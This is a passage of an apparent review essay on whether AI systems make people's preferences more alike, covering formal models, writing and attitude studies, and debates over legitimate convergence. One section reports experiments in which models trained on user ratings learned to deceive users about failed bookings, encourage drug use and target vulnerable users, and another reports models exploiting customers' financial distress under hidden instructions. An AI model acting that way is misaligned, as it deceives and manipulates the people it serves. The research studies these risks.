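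A longer horizon, however, gives a system time for slower kinds of influence to increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward when a person has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. A platform that lengthened its system's horizon to discourage clickbait could therefore give the system an incentive to get users addicted.

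No planning horizon removes the incentive for every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a system has an incentive to influence people whenever its horizon is an odd number of steps, and never when it is even. Real platforms are unlikely to work like that, but the case rules out any simple rule linking the length of the horizon to the incentive. Very short horizons also make systems less useful, since a tutor that can't plan beyond the next question can't teach a student algebra.

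### When influence makes people alike

This model includes only one person, Bob. A system that influenced a million people would make them more alike only under further conditions. One is a shared output, like the office thermostat, which gives the system an incentive to make people's tastes more similar.

Even when a system gives each person a separate output, people can become more alike if the same preference is the easiest to satisfy for all of them. Suppose everyone on a platform has Bob's scores. Some start out keen on gardening and others on chess, but each gives ordinary content 10 and would give conspiracy theories 100 once converted. A system that maximised real-time reward would convert them all without comparing one person with another.

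Rewarding a system for making people predictable can make their preferences more alike or more different. Some recommender systems predict what a user will click on from what similar users clicked on. People with unusual tastes are the hardest to predict this way, so the system gains if they become more like the rest of their group. But a system that models each person separately may do better by exaggerating the differences between people. Suppose Nina picks football videos 60% of the time and cookery videos 40%, while Paul does the reverse. The smallest change that makes both fully predictable is for Nina to watch only football and Paul only cookery, which widens the gap between their football shares from 20 percentage points to 100.

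People also influence one another. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step, a person's values move towards the average of her neighbours' values and towards her assistant's picture of her, which it builds up from her past values. Leaving out the model's other influences, the rule is:

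$$V(t+1)=V(t)+w\,\big(N(t)-V(t)\big)+\alpha\,\big(M(t)-V(t)\big)$$

*V* is the person's value on some scale, *N* is her neighbours' average, and *M* is the assistant's estimate of her value. The strengths of the pulls towards *N* and *M* are *w* and α. Suppose two neighbours start at +1 and −1, with *w* at 0.1. Without assistants, both are within 0.1 of the midpoint after 11 steps. With α at 0.2 and assistants that correct a tenth of the error in their estimates at each step, the neighbours take 41 steps to get that close. If the assistants never update their estimates, the neighbours settle at 0.5 and −0.5.

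In this model, lock-in preserves variety, but only by holding people to what they used to value. Tomašev and his co-authors worry mainly about that restriction. In their model, circumstances also change over time, and people with rigid assistants adapt too slowly. To measure this, they assume that each group has a best set of values for its circumstances at any moment, an assumption many value pluralists would reject. The outcome also depends on which values the assistants draw people towards. If every assistant drew its user towards the same default instead of towards her own past values, people would become more alike under the same equation, even if they never met.

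### Training on users' ratings

Experiments can test whether models learn to exploit people when training rewards it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then began a new round.

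They set up four situations in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and liked to hear encouragement.
- A tool for booking tickets failed, and users gave poor ratings if the chatbot told them so.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and were in a better mood later in the conversation if they did.
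- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and liked agreement.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use and to say that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political opinions.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy situation so that only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users described themselves in ways that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It could do this because their descriptions distinguished them from other users. If it had treated everyone alike, encouraging harm would have lost it good ratings from the other 98%. Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting, since a model usually has no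 information about the individual who will judge its answer.

Adding ordinary safety training as a safeguard had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. In the booking situation, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem.

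Some of this result was built in, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. It is still informative because it shows how quickly training produced that behaviour and how precisely the model targeted it. The experiment provides less evidence about Russell's claim. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training on conversations of up to ten was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. The model also mostly exploited what users already wanted, as with the therapy users who were tempted by drugs. Where it did affect people's choices, it treated different people differently, which would tend to make them less alike.

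The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that training on real users' ratings can contribute to flattery in a commercial product. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reports that flattery makes people trust and rely on a model more, so developers have little commercial reason to remove it.

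More recent models can also pick out a user's weak point. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended by default, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden instruction. When instructed to promote the voucher, it said the customer should take the voucher because money was tight.

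Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do so. To isolate this effect, Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Across the nine openly available models, the hidden goal increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. The difference for distress was 6.7 points. It made no difference whether customers said they had nobody to ask, and those who admitted knowing little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed to know a lot. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so the behaviour is not inevitable in a capable model.

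The study gave these models their goal in an instruction instead of training them on ratings, and it measured what they wrote, not whether their text changed anyone's mind. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The models that manipulated most on one task were not the ones that did so most on another, and the highest rates occurred only when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation, which is unusual in real products. Current models can exploit a weakness that a user reveals, but it is less certain that training on real users' ratings would teach them to do so unprompted, and none of these newer studies tested this.

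### Limits on how preferences may change

If no objective handles changing preferences well, designers could instead limit how a system may change them. This is the approach of Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so the task is to govern that influence. Their system would maximise an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

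- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's own preferences.
- Reflective endorsement limits how far the person would reject the outcome on looking back.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences move compared with a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making the person's factual errors worse.
- Empowerment requires the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what he or she wants.

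The inner-coherence constraint relies on a division of preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that make up a person's identity, and abstract values. The smoker who wants to quit has a conflict between the first layer and the last. Kanwal and Tran measure how far the layers disagree at each moment and require the total to stay below a limit:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,D_{\mathrm{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t)\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{coh}}$$

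*D*<sub>coh</sub> measures how much the layers of the person's preferences, θ<sub>*t*</sub>, disagree in the situation *s*<sub>*t*</sub>. The factor γ can give later disagreement less weight, and ε<sub>coh</sub> is the limit.

A system could satisfy this constraint by helping the smoker overcome her craving or by persuading her to stop caring about her health, since either would remove the conflict. Kanwal and Tran clearly prefer the first, since they suggest revising a practical goal when it undermines a deeper commitment. But their formula doesn't determine which layer should change. One of the measures of disagreement they propose, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, gives the same result if the two layers swap places.

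The constraint is even harder to defend when the conflict comes from the values themselves. Suppose a woman cares equally about looking after her ill father and about a career that would take her abroad. Her values give each option a probability of 0.5, but once she chooses one, her plans give it a probability of 1, so the layers disagree. The system could remove the disagreement by leading her to care about only one option. Value pluralists would say that she had lost something, because her difficulty came from correctly seeing that both mattered.

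A generous limit would leave room for such conflicts. Kanwal and Tran describe the limit as the amount of conflict that a system may induce, but the formula counts all of a person's conflict, including any she already had. Someone who was already torn enough would exceed the limit even if the system did nothing, and the system could then comply only by changing her. Designers could avoid this by counting only conflict beyond what the person would have had under a baseline, which is how the bounded-influence constraint works.

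The other constraints give her some protection. Bounded influence would stop a system from removing one of her values quickly, and epistemic integrity would stop it from doing so by lying about her father's health. Reflective endorsement helps less, because it uses the preferences she has at the end. By then she may no longer care about the value she lost, just as the converted Bob is glad he was converted. Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline of no intervention can be wrong for people already on a path that involves addiction or violence. Protecting their agency may call for more influence.

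Removing a person's inner conflict doesn't necessarily make her more like other people. If two people are torn between family and career, one might end up caring only about family and the other only about career, and so they would become less alike. They would become more alike if the system settled such conflicts the same way for everyone, perhaps because people who care only about their careers are easier to please.

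None of the five constraints would reliably prevent that, because they all concern one person at a time. Bounded influence could even hide it, since its formula compares the average preferences expected under the system with the average expected under the baseline. If designers estimated these by averaging over many users, a system could move everyone to the middle without changing the average. Checking each person separately would reveal the movement, though the limit might still allow it, as in the office. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the problem gets harder when many people influence one another, and leave it for future work. A constraint aimed at homogenisation would have to compare the spread of preferences across a population with the spread under a baseline. But it would also penalise a system that helped people reach agreement for good reasons.

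## What has been measured in people

Very few studies compare how much people's preferences vary with and without AI. Most measure something easier to observe, such as how people write, what ideas they produce, which options an AI agent picks for them, or what they say they think after using a writing assistant. The largest studies are about writing style, which has the least to do with preferences, and there is less evidence the closer a measure is to what people want.

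### Writing style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts. Most were Reddit stories, local news articles from Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers, dating from January 2018 to one or two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They scored the complexity of each text's language and calculated how much the scores varied among texts from the same month.

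After the launch, this variance declined relative to its earlier trend in all three collections, but each result has a complication. In the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT existed, and that earlier trend accounts for more than a third of the later rate of decline. In local news, variance dropped sharply at the launch itself, which is surprisingly early if the cause was journalists gradually adopting a new tool. The share of AI-written articles also did not significantly predict later changes in variance. On Reddit, the AI-written share did predict later changes, but the test used a 20-month lookback on data that end only two years after the launch.

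To test the cause directly, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50% in most cases, but the variance of the abstracts rose when Llama 3 corrected their grammar. The 21% to 50% range measures the effect of older models on old texts. It doesn't measure how much human writing has changed since 2022, although news reports have sometimes used it to summarise the whole study.

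Rewriting also made it harder for software to identify an author's party affiliation from a text. The software's score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would have scored 0.49. The errors leaned in one direction, with the software mistaking more Republicans for Democrats than before. Rewriting can therefore remove signs of an author's preferences from a text without changing the preferences themselves.

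Style can also converge on one group's habits. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared Indian and American writers who used autocomplete. The suggestions brought the writing closer to Western styles, so the Indian writers stood to lose more of their own style.

None of this is direct evidence about preferences. Someone who lets a model polish an email may like the result better than her own style, or like it less and accept it to save time. The text looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer her both versions when neither took any effort, and see which she chose.

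### Ideas

Two people can express different ideas in the same style, so researchers have also studied whether AI makes the ideas themselves more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI, and found a small increase in similarity that publication bias did not explain. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the increase at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI groups would be higher than one from the comparison groups about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The effect was stronger in tasks that restrict the subject of an answer than in very open ones.

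In the best-known experiment of this kind, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories alone, with one idea from an AI model, or with up to five. Lee (2026) summarises the results in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, a Korean article on AI and writing. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those people wrote alone. But stories in the AI groups were also more similar to one another. Similarity rose by 10.7% of the range found among unaided stories when writers were offered one idea, and by 8.9% when they were offered up to five. Other experiments have found similar effects. According to the review in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Padmakumar and He found that writing with an instruction-tuned model made argumentative essays by different people less diverse, and Anderson and colleagues found that users of a language model converged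 as a group even as each felt more productive.

PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes De Rooij and Biskjaer as saying that AI "can indeed lead people to think alike", but most of the studies they pooled measured what people produced while using AI. Part of each product came from a model, and models give similar answers to the same request. Writers who take their plots from the same source will write overlapping stories, even if they would think as differently as ever without it.

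A better test is to take the AI away. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days while the rest worked alone. On the seventh day, and again 30 days after the experiment, everyone worked without it. The ChatGPT users' creativity had returned to its earlier level, but their ideas were still more alike. This is one of the few results about people rather than their tools. The sample was small, so the study needs repeating, and the explanation may be mundane rather than worrying. For example, the users may have remembered some of the same suggestions or picked up the same way of setting out an answer.

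Even a lasting effect on people's ideas would differ from an effect on their preferences, since two people who think of the same three plots may still prefer different ones. But the first effect could lead to the second, because people can't choose an option that never occurs to them.

Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that AI makes the wording of people's writing more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. They tested this with personal statements from 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, a study that measured only wording could miss that ideas are converging, or wrongly conclude that they are diverging.

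### Choices made by AI agents

Choices are closer to preferences than style or ideas are. In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals asked what would happen if people let AI agents choose for them. They used data on 1,000 Americans who had shared their Facebook profiles with researchers between 2007 and 2012. For each person, they drew 100 pages the person followed, such as those of musicians or newspapers, and arranged them in 50 pairs. GPT-4o then recommended one page from each pair.

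A generic version of the agent was given no information about the person. A personalised version was given the person's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. For a human baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random, because the person had chosen to follow both.

They counted a set of choices as more distinctive when fewer other people followed the chosen pages. In their data, 12,353 people followed Eminem and 69 followed Edith Piaf, so picking Piaf counted as far more distinctive. They measured variety within one person's choices by how evenly the pages were spread over topics such as sport and music, and by how much the pages' followers differed in personality. The table gives the differences from the random baseline, in standard deviations.

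| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness from other people | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety of followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Both agents favoured popular pages, but the generic one did so more than twice as strongly. A woman might mostly follow obscure jazz musicians and have a few pages about gardening and football. The generic agent has no information about her interests, so when one of her pages is famous and the other is not, it tends to recommend the famous one, as it would to anybody else. The personalised agent has information that she likes jazz, so it recommends more of it. This keeps her choices different from other people's but narrows her own range, because jazz is the safest guess for her, and an agent that makes the safest guess 50 times will rarely pick gardening or football.

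All of these differences are small, and the random baseline probably exaggerates the loss of variety, because almost any consistent taste narrows a selection compared with picking at random. Suppose someone follows 50 music pages and 50 sport pages. About half of the random pairs will contain one of each. If she likes music slightly better and always chooses it when she can, she will choose music in about three quarters of the pairs, compared with half if she tossed a coin. Her choices would then be less varied than the baseline, even though no AI was involved.

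Another version of the paper, *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), compares agents with random picks and with people. On one of its measures, people differed from random picks by 0.41 standard deviations. Personalised agents that chose in a batch hardly differed from people, while those that chose one option at a time differed from them by 0.16 to 1.58 standard deviations. So how an agent chooses may matter as much as whether it is personalised.

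The study by Matz and colleagues measures how an agent would represent people's existing preferences. The people in the Facebook data never used an agent. They made their choices a decade or more before GPT-4o existed, and nobody asked whether they would have accepted its recommendations. Columbia Business School, where Matz works, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it summarises the research as showing that people who rely on AI agents make more similar decisions. If people came to rely on such agents, their behaviour would become somewhat more alike, and their tastes might follow through exposure, as Ruth's did in the office, but the study did not test either step.

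### Attitudes after writing with AI

Experiments with opinionated writing assistants measure what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey about their own opinions.

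*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues gave some people a biased AI writing assistant. Those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant as people who wrote alone, and significantly more likely to say in a survey that they held the same opinion. The researchers deliberately made the bias strong and picked a subject on which few people have entrenched views, so the experiment showed what such a tool could do, not what ordinary ones were doing.

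Much of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, followed this up with two more experiments, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to that position than people who wrote without help. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

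In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not. Most people who saw the suggestions thought them reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

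This is the best evidence so far that AI can change something close to a preference. Someone who turns against the death penalty now ranks one policy above another, whereas whether social media is good for society is partly a factual question. It is less clear how the change happens. People may adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written, or the suggestions may just bring one side's arguments to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) favours something like the second explanation. It reports that suggestions anchored writers' thinking around particular framings and affected which ideas felt natural to pursue next, but describes its own work as not strictly causal.

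Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people after the writing task, and Williams-Ceci and her co-authors also measured only short-term effects. Williams-Ceci's team had a good baseline from opinions collected weeks earlier, but they didn't survey people again weeks later. The effect may fade within days, or it may grow with repeated use.

The results also concern average attitudes, and a shift that is the same for everyone does not change the differences between people. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the assistant's position, the differences shrink by a fifth and the variance by 36%. If one assistant raises half the people's scores by half a point and another lowers the other half's scores by the same amount, a variance of 1 would typically rise to 1.25. Jakesch and colleagues used assistants on both sides of the question, so their experiment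 probably increased the overall spread of opinions.

The risk to variety of opinion therefore depends on how many people use assistants with the same leaning. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the worry that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. The similarity between different companies' models makes this more plausible, since people who switch assistants may encounter the same leaning again.

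### The lock-in hypothesis

If models influence people and then learn from what those people write, a small effect could grow. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some laboratory evidence that AI can influence people in this way. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases when the algorithm disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. However, judging faces is a perceptual task that has little to do with what people want.

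In reward lock-in, a system holds one person to their earlier preferences. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole populations, using "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persists while the alternatives dwindle.

In one mathematical model, a group of users and an AI system all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and reports the result to the system. The system combines everyone's reports and announces its own estimate, which the users then combine with what they already believed. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier reports. As a result, they count the same evidence twice and report back with too much confidence, which the system passes on to everyone else.

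Trust determines whether the errors die out. Let *N* be the number of users plus one for the AI system. The system gives each user's reported certainty a weight of λ<sub>1</sub>, and each user gives the system's a weight of λ<sub>2</sub>. Qiu and colleagues prove that the population is certain to fail to reach the truth if:

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

The left side is the factor by which old evidence grows on each round trip from the users to the system and back. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If both weights rise to 0.11, the factor is 1.21, so evidence from the beginning is counted about 45 times over after 20 round trips. New measurements can't outweigh it, and any errors in the first few become permanent.

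The threshold looks easy to cross with millions of users, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything that AI systems learn from sources other than their users. It also describes beliefs about a fact, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to tastes, such as a preference for tea over coffee, where there is no true answer. People might still double-count tastes they believe are popular in a similar way.

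They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, played people with differing views taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round the simulated people consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all of their opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and real people may not defer to an assistant in the same way.

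#### The chat data

Qiu and colleagues studied real use through WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a third-party website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts that users mentioned, grouped related concepts in a tree, and selected the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts tend to be far apart in the tree.

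Over the whole period, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have divided their work between the stronger and the weaker model, but they concede that this doesn't explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts.

They also looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops in diversity", but the method tests for a bend in the trend rather than a sudden drop. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches. Most of the other measures agreed at two of the switches, but the results were mixed at the third. Most other influences on users change smoothly, so a bend on the date of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it.

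A new version could have reduced diversity without changing what anyone believed. It may be better at certain tasks, and people may gradually bring it more of those and fewer of others. The mix of users may also have changed. To allow for that, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person with themselves over time. All six measures suggested that version switches reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure narrowly missed significance. They call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

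The concepts in people's messages are also an imperfect measure of their values. A student who pastes in an essay question about abortion mentions a value-laden concept without expressing a view on it. If a thousand students stopped doing that, the measured diversity could fall without any change in what they thought of abortion.

### Evidence that AI preserves or increases differences

The rise in diversity among GPT-3.5 Turbo users is one result against the homogenisation hypothesis. Flattery is another reason to doubt it, because an assistant that agrees with everyone pushes people further in whatever direction they were already leaning. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right. If both sides of a quarrel consulted such a model, their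 views would end up further apart.

Jakesch and colleagues came across the same tendency by accident. Their model had a hidden instruction to take one side, but when a participant argued strongly for the other, its suggestions would follow the participant's view. To stop this, they had to repeat the instruction throughout the participant's text. Without such an instruction, a writing assistant might mostly help people say more of what they already think.

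The Facebook study suggests that personalisation could have a similar effect, but research on personalised recommendations is too mixed to assume so. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials in which recommender systems created echo chambers, other studies that found the opposite, and reviews that reached no firm conclusion. They also argue that personalising language models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. These might be bad for each person's thinking, but they would at least differ from one another.

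The direction of a model's influence can also depend on its output. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for male and female characters after receiving an AI's recommendation. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and those that went against them reversed the bias.

Some writers have started to avoid words and constructions that readers associate with AI. This could keep human writing distinct from models' writing, but not necessarily varied, since everyone may avoid the same things. Even so, a 2026 study by Juzek, reported by Lee, found that the 20 words AI uses most had become more frequent in news articles in 26 of 34 languages, with an average rise of 15.1%. AI may have written some of those articles, so the figure doesn't show how journalists' own habits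 have changed.

Researchers who study how culture evolves object more broadly that new technology often adds variation as well as removing it. In Baillie Gifford's *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), Muthukrishna gives the example of the board game Go. When AlphaGo beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, it used strategies that centuries of human play had never produced. People then studied these strategies and played better. Ghafouri (2025) makes a related argument about knowledge in general in *A Theory of Information, Variation*. He accepts that AI reduces variety within specialised fields but regards this as only a first stage, which can supply material for new combinations.

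Go is a favourable case for this argument, because a better move wins more games and players can tell. It also shows how new variation and convergence can go together. Human players gained new strategies, but if every serious player studies the same program, their games may still come to resemble one another. In matters of taste, or of how to live, no score shows that an unfamiliar option is an improvement, so people have less reason to take it up. Ghafouri's second stage is only a theory so far, but both arguments are reasons not to assume that a decline measured over two years will be permanent.

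### Lasting change in values

None of these studies shows that AI has made people's values more alike in any lasting way. The autocomplete experiments changed attitudes but did not follow them for long. The study of 61 students followed people for a month but measured their ideas rather than their values. The chat data cover a year of real use but don't record what anyone valued, and the Facebook study used choices that people had made before the technology existed. None of the studies asked people why they held their views, so they can't distinguish a change in values from a change of mind about what the same values require.

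A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to use an assistant or not for several months, and record each person's rankings and reasons before, during and well after those months, including a period without the assistant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised studies on their own users, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters what a chatbot writes, much as Stray and colleagues did with social media feeds.

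Such a study would have to be large, because a change in spread is much harder to detect than a change in an average. If opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, researchers would need about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a point. They would need about 2,800 in each group for the same chance of detecting a 10% fall in variance. Measuring everyone beforehand would reduce that number, but people drop out of long studies, which would raise it again. It would also be hard to keep a control group unexposed to AI writing, since people who never use an assistant still read what others have written with one.

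## When agreement is legitimate

A longer experiment might show that an assistant had made people's preferences more alike, but not whether anyone was worse off as a result. Some disagreement exists only because people are misinformed or prejudiced. Few people would want to bring back the range of opinion Americans once had about racial segregation. Anyone who objects to uniform preferences therefore needs a way to tell good convergence from bad.

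### The case for convergence

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that developers should not align AI with people's existing preferences, whether averaged or represented in all their variety. Kazeev and Phan think those preferences often help keep societies poor, corrupt or unhappy. For example, where officials give jobs to people they know, it is rational for every family to use its connections. People come to see this as normal, which makes it harder to end. An assistant that adapted to local preferences would help everyone use their connections more efficiently.

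The survey evidence is mixed. About nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting a job through connections is common, but someone can believe that and still detest the practice. Fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, which is stronger evidence of their attitudes.

Kazeev and Phan would train every model to meet a fixed minimum, which they call a floor. A model should solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. By "lawful" they mean that it should not help people evade rules that ought to apply to everyone, though it need not support every statute. Above the floor, they want models to adapt to people, both on conventions such as date formats and on conflicts of value, such as between growth and conservation, where no outside standard shows that one side is right.

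Giving people accurate information works well for disagreements that rest on ignorance. People in rich countries tend to underestimate what share of the world's children are vaccinated. If every assistant gave them the correct figure, their beliefs would become more alike. Preferences that depended on the mistake, such as which charities to support, might also converge without anyone having to give up a value.

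Prejudice is a harder case. Kazeev and Phan cite caste segregation and corporal punishment. About 30% of adults worldwide consider corporal punishment necessary for raising a child properly. The floor would stop an assistant from telling parents that smacking is harmless, because there is evidence that it harms children's development and mental health. But some parents may accept the evidence and still think that obedience matters more. They are not making a factual mistake, and smacking is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. A developer who calls these parents wrong has to add a judgement about what children are owed, which is not part of the floor. Accuracy and honesty can justify much convergence about facts, but not all the convergence about values that Kazeev and Phan want.

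### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a standard, covering values as well as facts, for what a superhumanly powerful AI system should do. The system would act on what people would want under better conditions, not on what they ask for now. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. It is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

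For humanity as a whole, the system would predict what people would want if four things were true:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see inside the boxes.
- They thought faster, and so found better ways to get what they want.
- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.
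- They "had grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes how they would influence one another.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction of what a person would wish. Spread is how unpredictable the person's wishes are. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree with it, at a medium distance he would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance he could not understand it.

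Predicted wishes are coherent when those of many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote because the strength and clarity of each preference count. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60%.

Where wishes diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. The system should then probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill people's lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the system should not guess.

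These rules would protect disagreement fairly well, but Yudkowsky partly withdrew them in the same essay. He meant the initial design mainly as a way to ask humanity what should replace it, and he came to worry that requiring so much agreement would make the design too hard to replace. He decided to include the rules at the start only if they would not have that effect.

Yudkowsky also admitted that if 80% of humanity remained selfish even in the prediction, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. The second outcome would homogenise preferences by majority vote. He refused to forbid this in advance, because he thought that programmers who wrote their own list of rights into the system would be taking over the world. Instead, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could stop the system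 but not steer it.

Yudkowsky included the clause about growing up together because nobody grows up alone and because he thought social life helps make people kinder. But the clause raises a subtler problem, because influence can produce agreement by itself. For example, Maya and Tom from the network model start with opposite opinions. If the system predicts their wishes separately, it finds no agreement and leaves the matter open. If it simulates them influencing each other, and lets what they say become what they think, they soon almost agree, as they did in that model. The system could then act on this near-agreement, although the real Maya and Tom disagree as much as ever.

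The clause does not force that result. In a different simulation, people might recoil from one another or develop different specialities, and the system would then have to hold back. The amount of agreement it finds therefore depends on how it models social influence. Yudkowsky also wants the prediction to leave out influences that people would not want it to include. This is the main safeguard against agreement that comes from social pressure, which people would, on reflection, want the system to ignore.

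### Living with disagreement

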